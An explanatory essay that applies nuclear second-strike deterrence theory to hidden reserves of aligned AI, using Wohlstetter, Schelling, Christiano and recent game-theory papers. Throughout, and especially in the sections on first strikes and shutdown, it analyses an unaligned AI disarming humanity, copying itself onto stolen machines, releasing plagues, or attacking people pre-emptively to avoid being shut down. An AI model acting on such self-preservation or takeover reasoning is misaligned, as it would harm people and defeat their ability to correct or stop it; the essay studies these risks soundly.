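# Second-strike capability and hidden reserves for human-aligned AI

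## What is a second-strike capability, and why might human-aligned AI need one?

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate effectively after an enemy's attack. The term comes from nuclear strategy. A country has little reason to launch a surprise attack if it knows that, even after its best attempt, the other side could still devastate it in return. Nuclear powers therefore keep some of their weapons where an enemy would struggle to destroy them, such as on ballistic missile submarines.

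The same problem could arise between people and an artificial intelligence. Suppose advanced aligned AI, which tries to do what the people it serves want, exists alongside advanced unaligned AI, which pursues goals that conflict with what people want. If an unaligned AI could wipe out the aligned AI in one surprise attack, the amount of aligned AI people had beforehand would hardly matter. One response would be to keep a reserve of aligned-AI capability apart from everyday use so that it survives an attack.

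### Deterrence and the first strike

Strategists distinguish two ways to deter an adversary, that is, to persuade it not to act. Deterrence by denial makes an attack look likely to fail or to take more resources than it is worth, usually through air defences and thick concrete. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack feasible but threatens a penalty for it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, made much the same distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on global risks. She said an adversary holds back because its objectives look uncertain or would take too much to achieve, or because the penalties outweigh the gains.

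Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on the threat of punishment. But a force that can survive an attack also deters partly by denial, because it prevents the attacker from disarming its enemy, the one result that would make attacking attractive.

A first strike, as the term is used here, is an opening attack meant to destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. Strategists call such attacks counterforce. They target missiles, bombers and command posts, and hit cities and the economy only by accident. Lalwani described three ways a state could escape retaliation. It could destroy the whole enemy arsenal at once in a "splendid first strike", which would require locating every submarine and every mobile launcher. It could cut the networks that leaders use to decide to retaliate and to send the order. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the enemy had left.

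Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), an essay published by the RAND Corporation, argued that deterrence depends on the force that would survive an enemy's attack. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. He thought many Western commentators of the late 1950s were badly wrong to assume that deterrence was automatic because both superpowers had the bomb and a war would be suicide for both. The United States had reacted to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, by speeding up its bomber and missile programmes to match or overmatch Soviet technology. Wohlstetter objected that a side could match its enemy weapon for weapon and still be unable to strike back, since a single outdated atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete plane might destroy a great many supersonic jets and missiles on the ground.

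Wohlstetter used a worked example to criticize the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, each with its own missile, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an "insane adventurer" would attack. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter assumed in Rovere's favor that the bombers had ten separate bases, with shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, and still put the chance of a bomber surviving at around one in a million.

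That is less extravagant than it sounds, because ten thousand missiles against ten shelters is a thousand per shelter. If each missile independently had only a 1.5% chance of destroying its target (an illustrative figure, not his), a given bomber's chance of surviving would be 0.985^1000, or roughly one in four million. Any planes that happened to be in the air would then have to get past alert air defences.

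Numbers still matter, and Wohlstetter was just as critical of people who miscounted in the other direction. The columnist Joseph Alsop had argued that a Soviet attack would be astronomically difficult because it would have to hit at least 400 American bomber bases in the NATO countries alone. Wohlstetter replied that Alsop had overstated the number of bases more than tenfold, and that a salvo of a thousand missiles was well within a great power's budget.

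Two of his other complaints matter for any defender who faces an opponent it understands poorly. He said Western analysts kept assuming that the Soviets would attack in the way most convenient for the West, over the Arctic and through the warning radars, perhaps after days of visible preparation. He called these "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies". Analysts also took comfort from the uncertainty of a nuclear war, as if it affected both sides equally. But the attacker picks the time and circumstances and knows how accurate its own missiles are, so the defender's ignorance of their accuracy will not deter it.

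### Why the submarine became the model

Most American bombers were vulnerable because they sat on the ground, at airfields an enemy could find. According to Wohlstetter, many people believed that a third of the fleet was airborne and ready for combat at any moment. Congressional hearings in 1956 had put average flying time at 31 hours a month, about 4% of the hours available, and that figure included planes with part-empty tanks and no bombs. Missiles in concrete silos are harder to destroy, but silos can't move, so an attacker who knows where one is can aim more warheads at it.

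Submarines are protected because the enemy knows they exist but not where they are. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who joined Lalwani in the 80,000 Hours interview, explained why they are so hard to find. The search area is tens of millions of square miles. Seawater is almost opaque to electromagnetic radiation, so radar is far less useful than it is against ships and aircraft. That leaves mainly sound, but only low-frequency sound travels far in water, and it is distorted on the way and hard to pick out from the heavy background noise. Engineers design propellers, hull coatings and machinery to keep the boat quiet, and nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other. They can also stay submerged for months.

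The attacker also has to find all the submarines at the same moment. According to Winter-Levy, a submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one would leave the attacker open to devastating retaliation. Britain relies on submarines alone to carry its nuclear weapons. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks that travel their roads, an option the United States rejected because the public would not have accepted it.

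Submarines are a good model for surviving an attack, but retaliation takes more than survival. While Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile, was still in development, Wohlstetter warned against treating it as a guaranteed solution, because he thought surviving the attack was only one of six requirements a retaliatory force must meet. Better sensors may also make submarines easier to find one day.

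Where a secure second strike exists, superior strength matters less. Winter-Levy, crediting the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, said that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the issue and which will run the greater risk. He noted that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on matters that Moscow considers vital. In that case the second strike protects the poorer side from the richer one. With AI, the side with nearly all the resources might instead be the one that needs protection.

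### The strategy-stealing assumption

A well-known line of thought suggests that people with most of the world's resources would have little to fear from an AI with very few. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which people control 99% of resources and unaligned AI controls 1%, and asked whether people could expect to end up with at least 99% of the long-run future.

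The argument for yes, which Christiano credited to Jessica Taylor, relies on symmetry. If humanity is divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, and together they should hold 99%. This depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that any strategy open to the unaligned AI has a counterpart that a similarly sized group of people could use to gain a similar amount of influence. Christiano specified that the influence should be "flexible", meaning that people can decide later what to do with it, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

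In "strategy-stealing", a term from game theory, the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its plan. Christiano clarified in the comments under his post that he didn't mean watching a rival and copying each move, as "stealing" misleadingly suggests, which would leave the aligned AI permanently one step behind. Using the same procedure is quite plausible for making money, because the same investments work for both AIs and the proceeds go into different bank accounts.

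A disarming attack is another matter. Suppose that the AI's 1% is enough to destroy some fraction *f* of everything people hold, and that the AI loses nothing in the process. People's share of what remains is then

99(1 − *f*) / (99(1 − *f*) + 1).

If the attack destroys 90% of human holdings, people still have about 91% of what is left. At 99% destruction the two sides are level, and at 99.9% people have only 9%. The formula is a crude illustration because it treats all resources as interchangeable, when a real attacker would target the few things on which the rest depend. But it shows why a protected reserve could be so valuable. If people could guarantee that just 5% of their holdings would survive and stay usable, they would have 83% of what remained even if an attack destroyed all of the other 95%.

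One reply is that if one-hundredth of the world's resources can disarm everyone else, each of the 99 human groups could do the same. If all 100 parties tried at once, each would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of striking first, so the winner would be human 99 times out of 100. The strategy-stealing assumption then holds in theory, but only if people are willing to launch disarming attacks on everybody, including one another. In practice they would be neither willing nor organised enough to do it, and they might not even know that there was an unaligned AI to worry about. An unaligned AI could therefore use a first-strike strategy that people, for the most part, could not copy. With a second-strike capability, people would not need to strike first.

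Several of the eleven failures Christiano listed come close to disarming attacks, though he did not discuss those directly. Under "human fragility", he noted that an AI with no use for people could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, while people have no matching threat. He added that the asymmetry might run the other way, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure. Under "value-sensitive bargaining", he described a 1% minority that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split. The majority cannot make the same threat, and he could imagine this being "a big deal". He was less worried about recklessness. An agent indifferent to the world's survival can take gambles that a cautious one cannot, but he thought deliberate attempts to kill everyone were more likely to cause extinction than accidents, though technology could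 change this.

He concluded that the assumption is not really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. His fallback was that a large majority need not copy a minority's bad strategy when it can stop the minority from carrying it out. That is reasonable for threats the majority sees coming, but against a surprise attack it works only if the majority still has some ability to stop the minority afterwards.

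Others accepted his list of failures but drew the opposite conclusion. One commenter on *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a later post on the same forum, pointed out that unaligned AIs can cause wars, pandemics and food shortages, or even strip the oxygen from the atmosphere. These would hurt people far more than they would hurt the AIs, and people can do little comparable harm in return. The commenter added that people quarrel among themselves and have laws and taboos to respect, and that safety measures may make aligned AI less capable than its rival. The commenter called the assumption "more-or-less totally false" and not worth anyone's time.

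The two sides disagree about how much weight the exceptions deserve, and neither offers numbers. The pandemic objection is the strongest one against deterrence. A plague can kill the people an aligned AI serves without damaging any computers, so a reserve made up only of machines could survive the attack intact but have nobody left to act for.

This picture also assumes that people have built aligned AI. Christiano called failure to do so the most important way for strategy-stealing to break down. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on the post that he found it hard to see how the 99-to-1 world would come about, since he usually worried about scenarios in which nobody solves alignment and people deploy unaligned AI anyway. He could imagine the 99-to-1 world if alignment were mostly solved and someone then built an unaligned system by accident or out of malice. A reserve has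 a purpose in that world because there is aligned AI to put in it, which would not be true if nobody had solved alignment.

### The question and its literature

Hardly anyone has written directly about whether people served by aligned AI could deter an unaligned AI from a first strike by dispersing, hardening or hiding part of their AI capability. Research on AI and deterrence mostly concerns states, and how one government might discourage another's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. Work on hostile AI tends to focus on denial, which means making an attack unlikely to succeed. *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* considers a coordinated AI strike and proposes defences for computer networks, biology and physical infrastructure, as well as monitoring of AI systems and better tools for human decision-makers. It also warns that an attacker who wins decisively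 in any one of those domains could break the whole defence, which is an argument for keeping a reserve. Forum commenters have mentioned mutual assured destruction with an AI only in passing.

No one appears to have worked out what an aligned-AI reserve would contain, what it could threaten that an unaligned AI would mind losing, or who would give the order to use it. Nuclear strategists have answered the equivalent questions about missiles, but it is uncertain how many of their answers apply to AI, because they developed them for governments that had cities and populations to lose.

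## What would have to survive for aligned AI to strike back?

Wohlstetter listed six obstacles between an ordinary day in peacetime and a completed retaliation. A retaliatory force must:

1. keep up a stable peacetime routine within a feasible budget, which includes coping with false alarms and accidents;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission;
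5. get through active defences, meaning fighters and surface-to-air missiles;
6. destroy the target despite passive defences such as shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

Albert Wohlstetter listed six requirements for a second-strike force and wrote that "a system must get over all six." He was writing about bombers and missiles, so the AI equivalents of these requirements are extrapolations.

### From bombers to data centers

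The peacetime routine matters because a country will eventually give up a force that is too expensive or too dangerous to keep. Wohlstetter worried that widely scattered weapons would need such decentralised control that accidents would become a serious political problem over the years. A scattered AI reserve would have the same problem, and it could also become outdated within weeks. The French company Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 model for three more weeks before releasing the weights in October 2026. The extra training raised its scores in coding and cyber defence, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). A reserve sealed three weeks earlier would hold the weaker version. Its keepers could update it often, but each update also gives an attacker a chance to tamper with it.

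An AI needs more parts to survive an attack than a missile in a silo does. Its weights, chips, electricity supply and cooling all have to survive, as do the staff who can repair them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes sabotage of AI projects that ranges from covertly degrading a training run to striking a data center. Covert damage may be harder to notice than a bombing, because a degraded reserve may look healthy until someone needs it.

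Somebody must then decide to retaliate, and the order has to arrive. Wohlstetter expected Polaris submarines and other mobile platforms to have severe problems receiving orders, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio and destroy communication centres. An AI reserve cut off from the internet to prevent hacking has a similar weakness. It may not detect that an attack has taken place, and it may be unable to tell a real order from a forgery. An advanced AI could be very good at forging voices, video and documents.

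Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, argued that the system of control has to survive the attack it is meant to deter. They wanted the United States to put relatively more effort into protection, command posts and communications, and relatively less into bombers and missiles. The AI version of that advice would be to buy radios and secure codes before more chips.

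The decision is harder when nobody can reverse it. Wohlstetter explained that a bomber can take off on a doubtful warning because its crew will turn back unless they receive an order to continue. Nobody can reliably recall a missile, so leaders will wait for much clearer evidence before firing one and are less likely to fire at all. Starting up a reserve's computers is like sending off the bombers, while releasing self-spreading code against the attacker's machines is more like firing a missile.

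The bombers of 1958 needed fuel, tankers and overseas bases to reach their targets. A reserve AI would need a way to affect the world outside its building, such as a network connection, control of drones or factory machinery, or people willing to act on its advice. It would also need to know where its target was. Unlike a Soviet city, an AI that has copied itself onto rented or stolen machines may have no fixed location.

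Small forces are at a disadvantage against active defences. Engineers made Polaris and Minuteman, a land-based missile, small so that they would be easy to move or disperse, but Wohlstetter pointed out that this left less room for decoys and jammers. Similarly, a reserve small enough to hide would have little computing power for breaking through the attacker's security, while the attacker might control most of the world's remaining working computers. Acting would also reveal the reserve's position. Wohlstetter and Rowen warned that once a moving missile platform's first launch had revealed its location, an enemy could destroy it before it fired the rest of its missiles. A hidden AI takes the same risk when it starts sending traffic across the internet.

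Passive defences may be the hardest obstacle when the target is an AI. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons, accurate to about two miles, could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. With shelters that could withstand 100 pounds per square inch, the same result would take about 60 weapons, and with deep rock shelters it might take more than a thousand. An AI can protect itself far more cheaply by copying its weights to another machine. Retaliation would therefore have to aim at things that are hard to copy, such as chips, power supplies and factories, most of which people also depend on.

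### Multiplying the odds

Because a force has to clear every obstacle, the chances multiply. Suppose that each of the six steps has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others. The figure is made up, but it sounds fairly comfortable. The chance that all six work is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53,

which is little better than a coin toss. For a 90% chance overall, each step would have to work about 98.3% of the time.

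The force's chance of retaliating also can't exceed that of its weakest step. If the order to retaliate has only a 20% chance of getting through, and each of the other five steps has a 90% chance of working, the force has about a 12% chance of retaliating. A bunker that made survival certain would raise that only to 13%, while a better radio that gave the order a 50% chance of getting through would raise it to 30%.

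In practice the steps would not be independent. The chance of all six working could be as high as 90% if the same events tended to break several steps together, or as low as 40% if the failures never coincided. A bigger problem is that an intelligent enemy can lower the 90% figures. Wohlstetter stressed that an attacker can study how the defender would perform at each of the six obstacles and design its forces and defences to exploit the weakest. A communication link that works in nine exercises out of ten might work far less often against an opponent who has spent a year preparing to cut it.

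Keeping several reserves helps, provided they are separate. If three independent reserves each have a 53% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 90%. If each still has a 53% chance overall, but all three wait for an order over the same channel, which works 90% of the time, the chance that at least one works falls to 84%, and adding more reserves can't raise it above 90%.

Having at least one system that still works after an attack may not be enough. One missile submarine may be enough to deter an attack, but there is no evidence that a single surviving AI server could do comparable damage.

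### Why surviving weights are not a surviving force

The weights are by far the easiest part of a reserve to save. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a convenient example because its weights are free to download. It is only a guide to size, since a reserve would need a model that people had good reason to consider aligned. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*, lists scores close to those of the leading closed models of July 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, K3 scored 93.5%, against 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader test, it scored about ten points below Fable 5 when neither model used tools.

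All of this takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the chipmaker AMD's (2026) guide to running K3 on its hardware, so it would fit on one two-terabyte drive. People could put copies in a thousand safes around the world, and an attacker trying to eliminate the model would have to find every one.

Running it takes much more. AMD used eight accelerator chips, each with 288 GiB of fast memory, or about 2.5 terabytes in total. The whole model has to fit in that memory. K3 contains 896 sub-networks called experts and selects only 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Different tokens use different experts, so all 896 must stay loaded, and they account for about 93% of the model's size. A damaged or improvised machine therefore couldn't run the model with only a few experts loaded. Six chips have enough memory to hold the weights, and five fall just short. Losing one or two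 chips might therefore not stop the model from running, although AMD tested only the full set of eight.

Those eight chips provide one working copy. AMD's launch settings cap the server at 64 requests at a time. Its engineers ran 1,319 school-level maths problems to check that the model gave sensible answers, and they made no claims about speed. In *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, Martindale (2026) wrote for Tom's Hardware that the weights may be free, but deploying the model at scale for ordinary commercial use still takes serious hardware. An attacker with thousands of such servers could watch, plan and act in far more places at once.

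Electricity follows the same pattern. If one server and its cooling draw 15 kilowatts, a diesel generator would burn roughly 100 litres a day to supply them, and a 10,000-litre tank would last more than three months. A thousand servers would empty the same tank in under two and a half hours. Hiding enough fuel for one copy of a model is easy, but a force large enough to matter would need fuel deliveries, a power station or a grid connection, all of which an attacker can look for.

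### Retaliating, resisting and rebuilding

Besides retaliating, a reserve could keep resisting after the attack, so that the attacker never secures what it attacked for, or it could preserve what people would need to rebuild.

Retaliation requires all six steps. A submarine could wait for weeks before firing on a city, because the city can't move. An AI attacker would use those weeks to spread copies of itself and secure the hardware it had captured, so a reserve would probably have to act within days. The reserve would also need to threaten something the attacker values. Wohlstetter and Rowen argued that the Soviet Union valued its military power as well as its cities, and that a threat to destroy that power could add to deterrence. An AI would presumably value the chips it runs on, at least until it could replace them.

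The reserve would have to start resisting immediately. It would need to clean infected networks, help keep power and water running, advise any surviving governments and armed forces, and make captured data centers hard for the attacker to use. Wohlstetter and Rowen thought the United States needed forces and communications that could survive "for days, not hours or minutes" in case deterrence failed. A struggle against an AI might last months, and defending many systems at once would take a lot of computing power.

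But resistance is easier than retaliation in one respect, because the attacker comes to the defender. The reserve does not have to track down hidden copies or break into the attacker's strongest sites. If that removes two of the six steps, and each of the other four has a 90% chance of success, the overall chance is 66%. This kind of deterrence, called deterrence by denial, may suit AI better than punishment because it works even if nobody knows what an unaligned AI fears losing.

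A reserve meant for rebuilding can wait the longest. Weights, software, engineering records and spare parts could stay in storage for years, and the reserve would not need to fight anyone. But its keepers could rebuild only if the attacker had already lost or could not reach them, and they would need an industry to draw on. When data centers were attacked in 2026, the recovery from backups happened while most of the world's computing still worked. After a successful disarming attack, there might be nobody left making chips, and a chip factory takes years to build even in peacetime. An attacker that expects to stay in control would have little reason to worry about a reserve that is good only for rebuilding.

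### Four kinds of reserve

The capability itself could take several forms. The times in this table are rough guesses, and they assume that trained staff have survived.

| Reserve | Time until it can act | Main weakness | Job it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Hours if a suitable server is ready, otherwise perhaps months | Everything except the model is missing | Rebuilding |
| Idle chips, with weights and a power supply | Hours to days | Faults may stay hidden until the chips are needed | Delayed retaliation, rebuilding |
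| Running system, isolated from networks | Minutes to hours | Small, and unable to act until someone connects it | Retaliation, early resistance |
| Capacity converted from civilian use | Days to weeks | The attacker knows where it is and may already control it | Resistance on a large scale |

A server that nobody has switched on for a year may have failed parts or outdated software. Regular tests would reveal the faults, but they would also use power and give off heat that might help an attacker find the site. The first ballistic missiles had a similar readiness problem. Crews could not keep liquid oxygen in them for long, so Wohlstetter judged them less ready than bombers on alert, despite their reputation for push-button speed.

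A running, isolated system comes closest to a submarine on patrol. Its operators could send it news through a link that lets data in but not out, so it could detect an attack and prepare a response before anyone reconnected it. It also costs the most per unit of computing power, because the machines use electricity and staff time every day without doing ordinary work.

Civilian data centers easily clear the peacetime obstacle because they pay for themselves, and they hold far more computing power than any dedicated reserve could. But an attacker would probably destroy or take over the largest sites first. Conversion also works much better with warning. Wohlstetter and Rowen recommended that the Air Force practise scattering its tightly packed B-47 bombers to other airfields in an emergency, which helps only if somebody recognises the emergency before the missiles land.

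A combination looks better than any of the four alone. A small isolated system could stay running, with weights stored in many places. After an attack, its first task would be to load those weights onto surviving civilian machines that were free of the attacker's code. The reserve could then start small enough to hide and grow large enough to fight. But the whole plan would depend on the small system and on enough clean machines being left.

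### People cannot be copied

Anything on a drive can be copied perfectly to a thousand places, but nobody can back up the engineers who keep a reserve running, the officials who would authorise its use, or the population it exists to serve. Shelters can protect some people from blast, and a submarine crew can live sealed off for months, but no one can preserve a whole society that way. Even frozen embryos need living adults to bear them and bring them up.

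Deterrence theory has mostly assumed that there would be survivors. The Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and, as Wohlstetter noted, recovered extremely well. It could recover because most of its population was still alive, whereas an engineered plague might kill everyone.

Besides the deaths themselves, human extinction would leave nobody to decide how to use the "flexible" influence that Christiano wanted people to gain. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a reply to him, observes that some values require people to survive to work out what the resources are eventually for, while other values do not. An AI that wants as much as possible of some fixed thing could pursue it just as well in an empty world. An aligned AI could guard resources and follow old instructions there, but the people whose wishes it was supposed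 to learn would be dead.

Such an AI could still retaliate if its instructions allowed it. An attacker that believed this might hold back, so a reserve made up only of machines could deter an attack on people it had no way to protect.

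## When would striking first pay, and when does that make deterrence unstable?

A side may strike first because it expects to gain from an attack, or because it fears that an attack is coming and that waiting would be worse. This fear alone can start a war that neither side wants, and it affects the owner of a reserve as well as the enemy.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into war. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960.

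His example was a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Each therefore has a reason to fire in self-defence.

Schelling tested the idea by assigning each side a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 for a simultaneous attack and −0.5 for suffering a surprise attack. He then assumed that each side had a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, because of madness, an accident or a hidden preference for war.

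In this model, a small chance of irrational attack does not grow as each side worries about the other's worries. If the chance is 20% for each side, choosing peace is worth 0.64 and attacking an opponent who has chosen peace is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80%, choosing peace is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack at once. Below 50%, the only danger is an irrational attack, and above 50% war is certain. One unreliable side is enough to cause a war, because its opponent will attack in self-defence and, foreseeing this, the unreliable side will attack too.

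A standoff like this could seem quite safe until a small change tipped it over.

### How a reserve changes the incentives

A similar game with made-up numbers shows what a reserve can do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one side, and the other side's values are the same.

| Outcome | No reserves | Both sides have reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 10 | 10 |
| Strike a waiting opponent | 7 | 0 |
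| Suffer a strike while waiting | −50 | −25 |
| Both strike | −20 | −20 |

Suppose a side thinks its opponent will wait with probability *q*. Without reserves, waiting is worth 10*q* − 50(1 − *q*) and striking is worth 7*q* − 20(1 − *q*). Waiting is better only if *q* is above 30/33, or about 91%. So although both sides prefer peace to a successful attack, either will strike if it thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will.

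With reserves, waiting is worth 10*q* − 25(1 − *q*) and striking is worth −20(1 − *q*). The threshold for *q* falls to 33%, so waiting could be a side's best choice even if it thinks an attack is more likely than not.

Schelling's general rule for such games compares how much a player loses by mistakenly attacking with how much it loses by mistakenly waiting. Without reserves, a player loses 3 by mistakenly attacking (the difference between 10 and 7) and 30 by mistakenly waiting (the difference between −20 and −50). With reserves, the losses are 10 and 5, respectively.

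If only people have a reserve, they need to be 62.5% confident that the AI will wait, because a surprise attack would hurt them less. The AI needs to be 75% confident that people will wait, because it would gain less from a surprise attack. Both figures are well below 91%, so in this game one side's reserve gives both sides less reason to strike first.

Schelling went further and compared two enemies to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. Rival states argue about whether this applies to their computing, but few people would want to help an unaligned AI protect itself.

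The game also assumes that peace is worth more than a successful attack, which may not be true for an AI that could take everything. If a successful attack were worth 15 rather than 7, the AI would strike even if it were certain that people would wait. Schelling handled this case by multiplying the value of winning by the chance that surprise succeeds. If winning is worth five times as much as peace, holding back makes sense only if surprise succeeds less than 20% of the time. Reassuring such an AI that people would wait could help only once a reserve had made its attack likely to fail.

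The AI must also believe that people might wait, but people have good reason to shut down an unaligned AI as soon as they identify it. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that writers on AI risk had neglected the possibility that an AI would try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) includes a game in which people choose between trusting an AI and shutting it down, and the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. In that game, an AI that would have cooperated gets nothing if people shut it down first.

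*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma. People might be able to stop an AI only before it becomes far more intelligent than they are, and the AI could anticipate the attempt. Both sides might then have an incentive to strike first, even if both prefer to cooperate.

Reserves do not solve this problem in the game above. If the AI is certain that people will strike, it loses 25 by waiting and 20 by fighting, so it fights. To deter it, people would have to make fighting worse for it than a quiet shutdown. That is difficult if the AI regards a shutdown as the loss of everything it values. It might be possible if people could offer the AI something short of deletion.

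### How large a prize would justify an attack?

David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gave a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile. The attack disarms the enemy with probability π and wins a prize worth V. Otherwise it fails, and the attacker suffers retaliation that does damage D. Mounting the attack costs I in either case. If waiting is worth zero, the attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which gives

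V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit by attacking and 100 more if the target retaliates. With a 50% chance of success, the prize has to be worth at least 102 units. That falls to about 12 with a 90% chance and about 2 with a 99% chance.

The difference between 90% and 99% therefore matters a lot, and even poor hiding places could help. Suppose people have ten reserve sites and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, it has only a 90% chance of destroying them all, and the prize it needs rises from about 2 to nearly 12. This assumes a single surviving site could do the full 100 in damage, which is doubtful for a small AI reserve.

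The formula also assumes that the attacker loses nothing by waiting, which is reasonable in calm periods but not in a crisis. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that deterrence must make starting a war look worse than peace and also worse than waiting and risking an attack on unfavourable terms.

The formula can be extended to include the expected loss from waiting. Suppose the attacker thinks that, if it waits, it has an 11% chance of suffering 100 in damage from an attack by the other side, an expected loss of 11. With a 90% chance of success, the attacker would strike even if there were no prize. With a 50% chance, it would still need a prize of 80. A reserve can therefore deter even a frightened attacker if it leaves the outcome in real doubt, but it might fail in a crisis if the attacker is 90% confident of success.

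### Does an AI race leave the loser unable to strike back?

Tan writes mainly about a race between two states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. He argues that such a race lacks the restraint of a nuclear standoff because "there is no credible threat of a second strike."

In his model of the race, π is the chance that the first AGI is aligned with the state that deploys it, and D is the cost of a global catastrophe if it isn't. The leader and the follower both suffer the catastrophe, so D is the same whether a state goes first or second. It drops out when a state compares the two. If S is the follower's share of the benefits, a state prefers to go first once the prize reaches

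V* = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Tan assumed S was close to zero because he expected the leader to dominate the follower militarily, economically and politically. With I = 1 and π = 0.5, the threshold is then 2, compared with 102 in the nuclear case. Raising D to a thousand or a million would not change the threshold. Tan used the term "suicide region" for cases where a state deploys to avoid coming second, even though it expects to lose by deploying.

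The threshold depends heavily on the assumption of total dominance. If the follower kept a quarter of the benefits, the threshold would double, and if it kept 40%, the threshold would be five times as high. With an even split, going first would have no advantage. But D would still not affect the decision, because sharing the benefits doesn't change who suffers from a catastrophe.

A second strike would change the decision in a different way, by imposing a cost on the leader alone. Tan's own proposal for private liability shows how. He considered making the leader post a large sum that it would forfeit for deploying an unsafe AGI. If the follower gets no share of the benefits, the threshold becomes

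V* = (I + (1 − π)D_private) / π,

where D_private is the leader's liability. This has the same form as the nuclear formula. Retaliation would be like a fine that needed no court to collect it, so a loser that could still retaliate would restore much of the restraint that Tan found missing.

The loser would have no second strike only if the winner's AGI could neutralise the loser's existing weapons and any hidden AI before the loser could use them. Deploying an AGI would not do this by itself. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues discuss, doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome all the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent. Others expect spies to erode any lead. If a disarming strike did become possible, Tan's conclusion would be much stronger.

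Tan also discussed a more hopeful model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. He replied that they modelled the choice before a race begins, whereas he modelled a race already under way. Even so, his result depends on each state expecting its rival to deploy if it holds back itself.

An unaligned AI attacking people is closer to Tan's nuclear case than to his race. If the attack failed, the AI itself would suffer the retaliation, so D would count fully against attacking. But this holds only if people have something that would survive the attack and do damage the AI cared about.

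### Why people and an AI might fight at a loss to both

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) used this idea in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to ask why people and an AI might fail to reach such a bargain.

Suppose two sides are dividing resources worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and war would cost each side 10. Each then expects 40 from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40.

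Disagreement about who would win can ruin this bargain. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Goldstein considered such misjudgements especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. They would also be fighting a new kind of war with new weapons.

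Changes in power can also give one side a reason to strike first, even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose the AI will have a 90% chance of winning next year. It will then expect 80 from fighting, so it will concede at most 20. People who fight now can expect 40. Unless the AI can bind itself to today's terms, people have a reason to attack immediately. Goldstein expected shifts like this to be common because AI capabilities may jump suddenly and AI systems may improve themselves.

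A reserve could reduce this pressure. If it could raise the AI's losses from the war from 10 to 50, the AI would expect only 40 from fighting next year, and people could hope to keep up to 60. Attacking now would no longer be certain to leave them better off than waiting.

A war might still be hard to limit once it started. Goldstein pointed out that states often agree on limits, such as sparing cities, because each has cities of its own to protect. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory. He suggested that giving AI systems some physical territory might make agreement easier. That territory would also provide a target for retaliation.

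Goldstein restricted his argument to AI with roughly human-level power. He thought a dramatically stronger AI would lose so little from conflict that models of strategy would no longer apply, just as people don't bargain with the ants they step on.

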